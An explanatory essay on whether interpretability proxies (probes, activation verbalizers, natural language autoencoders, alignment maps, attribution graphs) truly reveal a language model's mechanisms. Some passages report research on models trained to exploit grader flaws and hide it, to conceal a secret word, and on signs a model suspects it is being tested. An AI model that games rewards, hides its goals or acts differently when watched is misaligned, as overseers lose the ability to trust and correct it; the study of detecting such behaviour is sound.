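Suppose a probe predicts words' parts of speech from a model's activations with 97% accuracy. The model may have computed each word's part of speech, or its activations may only identify the words, while the probe has memorized from its training examples that "walk" is usually a verb and "table" usually a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that researchers first give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabel the whole corpus to match, so that "walk" might be an adjective wherever it occurs. The original model was not trained on these random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them from its own training data. *Selectivity*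 is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this random labeling, called the *control task*.

Here is an invented example with two probes, each tested on 1,000 words:

| Probe | Real labels correct | Random labels correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 960 | 700 | 26 points |
| Small neural network | 970 | 920 | 5 points |

The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it can memorize almost any labeling, so its 97% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found a similar difference on part-of-speech tagging, where linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. When selectivity is low, the information may still be there, but as Barez and colleagues put it, we can't tell whether the probe relied on it.

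The control also has problems. Its random labels depend only on the word, and activations usually carry information about which word it is, as the untrained networks of Heap and colleagues showed. So a high control score is partly due to the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.5% on a control task, 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so pure memorization is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts how many bits it takes to encode the labels given the activations,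 which penalizes a probe for needing a lot of data or a complicated rule.

Researchers can also design a control for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state occurs. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

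The same concern applies to learned alignment maps, which researchers train to match a model's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm.

### Decodable information and used information

A selective probe shows that information can be decoded from the model's activations, but not that the model uses that information.

Suppose a model rates film reviews, and its last activation has two entries. The first is positive for praise and negative for criticism. The second is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. The rating is three times the first entry plus zero times the second. A probe can read the tense perfectly from this activation, and no control task would cast doubt on the probe's result, but setting the second entry to zero doesn't change any rating.

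Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses as its benchmark an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Researchers asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an attribution graph suggested that the model represented Texas internally before answering "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature, which belonged to a learned proxy, and put in one for California. The original model then answered "Sacramento". A probe could have found Texas in the activations, but only the change in the answer shows that the model relied on it.

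### When the verbalizer already knows the answer

A verbalizer's knowledge is harder to control for than a probe's, because it comes from training on vast amounts of text rather than a few thousand labeled examples. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tests two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbalizer while it reads a prompt, and needs no extra training if the verbalizer is a copy of the original model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Li and colleagues define *privileged information* as information that one can get by looking inside a model but not just by prompting it.

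The first test used a benchmark from earlier work that asks for facts, such as the currency of the United States. As a baseline, the verbalizer's underlying model received the original text and the question, without any activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline averaged 64%, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A high score on this benchmark therefore isn't evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the input text.

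Li and colleagues then showed how a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the prompt. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama, and asked the same questions. This also scored 64%, averaged over the six types of question. If the original model has processed "the currency of Japan is", its activations contain enough to recover the word "Japan", and any competent language model can supply "yen". The answer would be the same if the original model had never learned that fact, so it isn't evidence that the model did. The experiment doesn't establish that verbalizers actually work this way.

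For a more direct test, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the original model on facts about them, such as their countries and favorite foods. In one version, the facts fitted the names, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In a second version, they shuffled the facts among the people, and accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers agreed better with the unshuffled facts, even though the model it was reading had learned only the shuffled ones, so it seems to have guessed from the names. In a third version, they made up the attributes as well as the people, and both methods scored zero on every question.

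Finally, they reversed the situation by training the verbalizer on made-up facts that the original model did not know. They argue that a faithful verbalizer should then score zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%. Some of this could be guessing, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But LIT averaged 27% in this test and 24% in a matched test where both models had learned such facts, so whether the original model knew the facts made no visible difference.

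These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly tested factual questions. Better evidence for verbalizers comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers trained on the ordinary versions of four models read activations from versions trained to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Their explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers weren't trained on these altered models, so they can't have memorized which word each one was hiding.

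A verbalizer that names a model's secret word could still have guessed it from hints in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied a verbalizer to the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, and it named the secret word for most of the models. If both models read the same text, subtracting should remove much of what their activations share, including information about the text. Guessing is then a less likely explanation, though subtracting may not remove every trace of the hints.

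### How a natural language autoencoder works

The verbalizers in these two experiments come from *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several versions of Claude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method scores a description by how well a second language model can use it to rebuild the activation, so it doesn't need a correct description for each activation.

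The first component, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the original model. Researchers use a fixed prompt to request a description of a vector, and they replace one token's embedding with the activation $h$. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages of text, $z$.

The second component, the reconstructor, starts as a copy of the original model's early layers, up to the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ but never sees $h$. A learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into a guess at $h$. Training tries to minimize the average squared error:

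$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\Big[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\Big]$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. All activations have length one, and researchers report the fraction of variance explained, as they do for SAEs.

Two plain copies of the model can't start learning from this, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. To give training a *warm start*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first cut text passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cutoff. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, an NLA typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance. Claude was given only the text, so its summaries are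 guesses about what the activation contains.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring outputs more likely. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each back into a vector. If four descriptions have squared errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression, with the true activation as its target. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

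This stage penalizes the KL divergence between the verbalizer's next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. Without this penalty, the verbalizer could drift into a code that only the reconstructor can decode. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

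### How often the descriptions are wrong

An NLA often invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims about the input text, and found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specifics. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details such as quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

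Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, yet for the Claude models the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and got a worse result. The better the reconstruction, the more unsupported claims and writing errors the descriptions contained. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For a passage giving the rapper Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained three different names, all wrong.

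The descriptions were still useful. A language model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. It also answered questions about the text's topic, grammar and other features with 79% to 86% accuracy.

A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. A verbalizer that correctly named a model's secret word would be marked wrong on this test, because the word never appears in the text. Checking against the text therefore can't distinguish the claims most valuable to someone investigating a model from inventions. But this can't explain most of the errors, since a passage about Jonn Hart gives a model no reason to represent three wrong names.

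### The rabbit and the auditor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the things an NLA describes affect the model's behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Opus normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus had started the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and they added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

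$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the steering works only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

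The result shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that affects Opus. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because a vector that only promotes the word "mouse" could have the same effect. A second experiment partly addresses this concern, using a prompt in which even numbers earned a reward. Opus gave even numbers although the user asked for odd ones. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But this behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

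Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested its method, the NLA, in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, which included putting chocolate in recipes. The agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the target's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

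Li and colleagues' result raises the question of whether the NLA's verbalizer was describing the activation or relying on its own knowledge. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned about the grading flaws and might have mentioned them whatever the activation contained. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs that read a later layer didn't mention the grading system at all, although they did mention particular habits. Earlier research had likewise found a feature for the grading flaws just before the middle of the model and not in later layers. If the verbalizer had been relying on its own knowledge, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

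### An autoencoder that learned from false statements

Every NLA gets its vocabulary from Claude's guesses. In a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers tested how much the finished descriptions depend on those guesses. They used Anthropic's released code and varied only the guesses, training on 20,000 documents, a fifth of the original number. An NLA with normal guesses explained 70% of the variance.

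First, they added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning ran for about 780 steps and removed the sentence from every description in fewer than 100. In a harder version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing a list in the text to the city's trading networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it.

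The likely reason is the 150-token limit on descriptions. A sentence that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

For the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to make entirely false statements related to each text. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. It often still quoted the last word of the text correctly. They trained one NLA on these false statements and compared it with the normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims both NLAs made about a set of 1,000 new texts.

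| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text, since nobody knows what would be true of the activation. The two NLAs finished with almost the same reconstruction, although 99.3% of the claims in one were implausible. Reinforcement learning made that NLA's claims slightly more plausible, but made the normal NLA's claims less plausible. Lek and colleagues, who cite this experiment, found a similar decline in their own training runs.

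It isn't surprising that reinforcement learning removed Carthage but left the falsehoods. Carthage took up space, whereas a false statement can be as short and informative as a true one if the reconstructor learns to decode it. For example, if the verbalizer swapped the words "dog" and "recipe" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the loss would be the same, but the descriptions would call dogs recipes. True descriptions do have an initial advantage because the reconstructor starts out with the ordinary meanings of words, which is probably why the false NLA began so far behind. The KL penalty doesn't favor truth, because it keeps the verbalizer close to its warm start even when the warm start was false. Paraphrasing wouldn't reveal the problem, since a paraphrase of a false statement is false in the same way.

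A simpler explanation for much of the score is that both NLAs got the end of the text right. One test passage broke off after "exer", partway through the word "exercise". Both descriptions quoted "exer" correctly but invented most of the surrounding detail. A typical description has three paragraphs, and the last covers the final token. Earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two made little difference. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, it still explained 67% of the variance. A high score may therefore come mostly from quoting the last few letters correctly, so it is very weak evidence that the rest of the description is true.

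These results come from one small, older model and a small set of documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance (61%), but a much larger share of its claims were true. So we can't assume the 7.6% is typical of large models, and nobody seems to have tried the false warm start on a large model.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue, for a more general reason, that a description can reconstruct an activation well without being true. An NLA might, for example, describe an activation as a state that goes with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part *identifies* the activation, which may be enough to reconstruct it. The second *characterizes* the activation by saying what it does in the model. If the second part instead claimed that the model is estimating the reader's social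 class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim was true.

The distinction between decodable and used information applies here too. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to reconstruct the activation, just as a probe's accuracy shows that a label is decodable. Neither shows what the model does with that information. Šekrst and Geld point out that Anthropic's test of deleting claims covered only claims about the input text, so it did not measure how well the reconstructor can be used to judge claims about the model's reasoning.

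Their argument is philosophical, but Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related idea on one released NLA. He used the NLA's own reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The true description fitted better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was a fluent description with a single claim changed to a false one, the true description fitted better only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance. The paper is a draft, and its "true" descriptions are the NLA's own, which could contain errors. All the claims were about the conversation, where falsehoods should be easiest to catch.

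Checking every claim about an activation's content would not establish whether those claims describe what the model computes next. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), for example, defines a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, even if it does not describe that later computation.

Anthropic's researchers don't treat reconstruction as proof. They read descriptions for recurring themes rather than individual claims, and they try to confirm their findings with other methods. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some that paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. These examples are good confirmation because they exist independently of the NLA. In another case, Opus ignored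 a tool's incorrect result, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already computed the answer. An attribution graph supported this. The graph also relies on a learned proxy, but that proxy wasn't trained on Claude's summaries, so it is unlikely to reproduce the NLA's fabrications.

Šekrst and Geld accept this practice but object that it works less well for the questions that matter most, such as whether a model believes that it is being tested or whether a deployed model has a hidden goal, because nobody can look up the answers. Anthropic found signs in the descriptions that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs, and steering the model toward or away from a representation of being tested raised or lowered them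 as expected. Šekrst and Geld think this shows that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But it could be responding to the artificial style of the prompt or the format of the benchmark, and need not be a belief about being tested.

The objection is right about what the descriptions can prove, but further tests are possible. Someone could write real requests in the style of a benchmark and tests in the style of real requests, then check whether the descriptions follow the style or the prompt's actual purpose. Šekrst and Geld suggest building on the rabbit experiment by changing one characterizing claim in a description and checking whether the reconstructed vector moves. If it doesn't, the reconstruction doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behavior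 changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also suggest reporting identifying and characterizing claims separately, so that nobody takes a reconstruction score as support for both.

### Limiting what the verbalizer can add

Some researchers have tried to change the training instead. Denamganaï proposes rewarding descriptions that fit an activation better than similar but false ones. Lek and colleagues found that ordinary reconstruction can fail to reward correct information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the remaining two average to (0, 0), just as all four do, so the best guess is (0, 0) and its expected squared error is 1 with or without the description.

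In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation, and the verbalizer earns a reward when its description helps remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" identifies the original as (1, 0). In the three models they tried, most of the gain in usefulness remained, and unsupported claims increased less. They acknowledge that the reward can still favor unsupported wording because it doesn't check whether a claim is true.

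*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the verbalizer's input to a small set of concepts. An encoder turns each activation into 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, much like an SAE. The verbalizer, a language model called the decoder, receives only these concepts and a question about the original model's behavior. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a likely answer. Users can check an answer by looking up the few concepts behind it. For example, when the original model refused a harmful request, its explanation typically cited the user's safety, while the decoder's answer cited legal liability. Huang and colleagues found that concepts related to liability were active.

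This makes it easier to notice when the decoder has no basis for an answer. But the decoder can still use its own knowledge, since it is a fine-tuned copy of the original model and can guess "yen" from a concept for Japan. Interpreting the concepts also involves the same difficulties as interpreting SAE features. In one example, the question was whether the model assumed a user was male, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

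## Can a proxy test a hypothesis about the model's mechanism?

A proxy can suggest a good hypothesis about a model even if parts of the proxy are wrong. When a false feature leads to a false hypothesis, the usual result is one failed experiment. Testing a hypothesis is harder, because a test is only useful if it could show that the hypothesis is false. A hypothesis that came from studying a proxy will tend to fit the proxy even if it is false of the model, so the test has to use the original model.

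A proxy also affects which hypotheses researchers think to test. If a CLT merges two of the model's steps into one, researchers who study the CLT have no reason to look for the second step, and all the connections they do test may turn out to be real.

Even an experiment on the original model can depend on a proxy. Researchers must choose which part of the model's internal state to change, and they often train a module to choose it. The experiment may then succeed because of what the module learned rather than how the model works.

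### Moving an intermediate result

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and researchers hypothesize that it first computes $a+b$, stores the result, and then adds $c$. To test this, they run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the part of its state where they expect $a+b$ to be, which should represent 9. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite the same part of the state with the recording. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12. This technique is called an *interchange intervention*. The input that supplies the state is the *source*, and the input that receives it is the *base*.

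The network would normally output 15 for the source and 6 for the base, so an output of 12 shows that the researchers moved part of the calculation and left the rest behind. But it doesn't show which part they moved:

| Numbers in the moved state | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 9, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 16 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 12 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 8 |
| $a$ alone | 9 | 9 |
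| All three | 15 | 15 |

Every number in the first source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so moving any pair adds 6, and all the hypotheses predict the same output. With the second source, each hypothesis predicts a different output. A single successful swap is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers have worked out what the rival hypotheses predict.

This test is based on the idea of *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a part of the network's state, and changing the variable always has the same effect on the output as changing that part. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers usually test only changes that some input could produce. In the adding network, they would replace $a+b$ with its value on another input, but not with an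 arbitrary number.

Even if every swap succeeds, the network may not have added $a$ and $b$ yet. It could store them separately in the swapped part of the state, and moving both would have the same effect on the output as moving their sum. To rule this out, researchers would have to look for a smaller part of the state where a swap changes $a$ alone.

### Learning where the result is

In a real network, the intermediate result may not be in any one neuron. Consider a layer with two neurons, where $S$ stands for $a+b$:

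$$h_1 = 0.6S - 0.8c, \qquad h_2 = 0.8S + 0.6c$$

The next layer outputs $-0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$, which equals $S + c$. The base (1, 2, 3) gives the state (−0.6, 4.2), and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (0.6, 10.8). Copying only the first neuron from the source to the base gives an output of 5.76, and copying only the second gives 15.24. Neither output is 12, the sum of the source's $a+b$ and the base's $c$, although the network does represent $a+b$.

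The sum lies along the direction $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, because $r \cdot h = S$ for every input. Researchers can therefore replace the state's component along $r$ and leave the rest alone:

$$h' = h_{\mathrm{base}} + r\,\big(r \cdot h_{\mathrm{source}} - r \cdot h_{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

Here the bracket equals $9 - 3 = 6$, so $h'$ is (−0.6, 4.2) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 9), and the output is 12.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, uses training to find such directions. Researchers keep the network's weights fixed and decide how many dimensions each variable of the algorithm should have. They run the algorithm to compute the correct output for each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts a rotation of the layer's state so that swapping the chosen dimensions produces those outputs as often as possible. Researchers measure success by *interchange intervention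 accuracy*, the share of test swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The rotation is itself a learned proxy, and its training labels come from the hypothesis. Training therefore favors directions that make the hypothesis appear true, and in some networks it finds them even though the hypothesis is false. Suppose a network stores $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate neurons and adds them all in one step, without ever computing $a+b$. Swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ still changes the base state from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts. Every other swap for $a+b$ also succeeds, so the accuracy is 100%.

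Testing the rivals, $b+c$ and $a+c$, would reveal the problem, because the directions $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ do equally well for them, so this network has no preferred pair. In the two-neuron network, a search for $b+c$ would fail, because that layer has already merged $a$ and $b$ and no longer has separate information about them.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation is a linear map, which limits what it can contribute. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this limit, and some concepts in neural networks do seem to have a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues therefore asked what happens when the map can be any function, as long as it has an inverse. They proved that any algorithm for a task will then pass every interchange intervention on any network, under five assumptions:

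1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption, although it sounds strong, is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory when a model's last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

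Roughly, the theorem holds because each state identifies its input. The map can therefore recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and put the intermediate result in the dimensions that researchers will swap. After the swap, the inverse map can produce a state that the remaining layers turn into the required output. So the algorithm runs in the map, while the network only preserves information about the input and turns states into outputs.

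This trick doesn't work on the two-neuron network from earlier. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give it the same state, so the second assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect knowledge of the network and its states. So they also tried training nonlinear maps on real networks.

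In their first task, the network receives four short vectors and outputs whether two comparisons have the same answer: whether the first two vectors are equal, and whether the last two are. The hypothesis was that the network works out the two equalities separately and then compares them. With a rotation, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, which suggests that the two equalities are hard to find there. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also achieved over 80% on a network with random weights, which hadn't learned the task.

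The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothetical algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times or switch places. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on the untrained version of every model. An untrained model can't complete the sentences correctly, so it can't be using this algorithm.

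Linear maps gave more plausible results on this task. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose during training at about the same time as the model's own ability, and it came close to 100% only when training had finished. This makes the linear result seem more likely to reflect a fact about the model. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize this intuition, and the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

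In what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma, a linear map can miss a variable that the network represents nonlinearly, but a flexible map can succeed whether or not the network uses the variable. Probes have the same problem because a flexible classifier can learn the labels itself. Changing the network's state instead of just reading it doesn't remove the problem if a trained map determines the change.

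### Effects through an unused path

Even a linear swap can change the output by a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A network with three neurons can illustrate it. It receives a number $x$ and returns it unchanged:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first also contains $x$, but the output does not depend on that neuron. The second would strongly affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero on every input.

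Now suppose DAS picks the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third neuron. With $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along this direction gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap gives the source's output for any pair of inputs, because it carries information about $x$ from the first neuron into the second, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and reported finding it in language models, both in the task with two names and in factual recall.

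Deleting the direction wouldn't expose the illusion. For $x = 5$, removing the state's component along it changes (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output drops from 5 to 0. The deletion also works by activating the second neuron, so the drop doesn't show that the network needs this direction. Swapping the neurons one at a time is more informative. Swapping the first or second has no effect on the output, while swapping the third changes it completely. Another warning sign is that the intervention makes the second neuron nonzero, which never happens on an ordinary input.

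Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because their definition also covers explanations that most people would accept. They also argued that the examples in language models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

A two-neuron network shows how a loose definition of an illusory direction could go wrong. Suppose the network's state is always $(x, x)$ and its output is the first neuron. The state varies only along (1, 1), so this is a natural direction to pick. But (1, 1) is the sum of (0, 2), which doesn't affect the output, and (1, −1), along which the state never varies. If any such split made a direction illusory, the only direction this network uses would count as illusory.

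The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. The direction in the three-neuron network controls the output, which may be enough for someone who only wants control, but it is a bad explanation of how the network normally computes $x$.

### Proxies with a concept built in

Researchers can also choose a concept in advance and train a proxy around it. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* to learn how concepts such as food quality affect a model's ratings of restaurant reviews.

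Suppose the original model gives four stars to "Great food, slow service". To find the effect of the food, someone writes a counterfactual version, "Awful food, slow service", and the model gives it two stars. Researchers use such pairs to train a *causal proxy model*. The proxy learns to give the first review four stars, as the original does, but to give it two stars when researchers replace the part of the proxy's hidden state reserved for food with the same part from a review that criticizes the food. After training, researchers can estimate how food affects the original model's rating of a new review by changing the proxy's hidden state, without rewriting the text.

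Accurate predictions from the proxy are good evidence about the original model's behavior on counterfactual inputs. They are not evidence that the original has a separate state for food quality, because the researchers chose that concept and reserved a place for it in the proxy. Two original models with different mechanisms could have the same proxy if they gave the same ratings.

Wu and colleagues also found that the best proxies predicted ratings about as well as the original model, and they suggest deploying the proxy in its place. An explanation of the proxy would then be about the model in use, so nobody would have to show that it holds for the original.

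### Attribution graphs as hypotheses

DAS and causal proxy models both require someone to specify the variables first. Ameisen and colleagues contrast this with their replacement model, which learns its features without a task or a list of concepts. They use this model to build attribution graphs. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely next tokens, and each edge is one node's direct contribution to another.

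For example, suppose feature A has an activation of 2, and the weight from A to feature B is 0.5. A then contributes 1 to B. If another feature contributes 0.4 and a reconstruction error contributes −0.1, B's total input is 1.3. These contributions add up exactly because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the model's attention patterns and its normalization for that prompt.

Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer to features that fire after a "(B)" in the prompt. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because the model uses attention for that step.

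The graph also doesn't explain where its error nodes come from. This gap is large, because without the corrections these nodes represent, the replacement model matched only about half of the original model's top tokens. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

Some of these tests can hardly fail. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C. Researchers suppress A by subtracting the direction it writes, and measure B by how far the model's state points in the direction B detects. With attention frozen, the drop in B follows almost entirely from the angle between those two directions, both of which are proxy weights. Ameisen and colleagues say that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm such direct connections. The informative result is the change in C or in the output,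 because it depends on how the original model's layers respond.

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. This is fairly good, but they ignored the sign of each effect, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph was right about which features would rise and which would fall. The correlation also includes some of the direct connections that are almost certain to pass the test.

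Making the same change in the replacement model and in the original produced effects one layer later with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph built from the replacement model is therefore more trustworthy for tracing one or two steps than for tracing a long chain.

The tests in individual case studies are easier to pass than these averages suggest. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features together, try a range of layers, and report the layer with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its usual value. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that the larger change makes up for the missing part.

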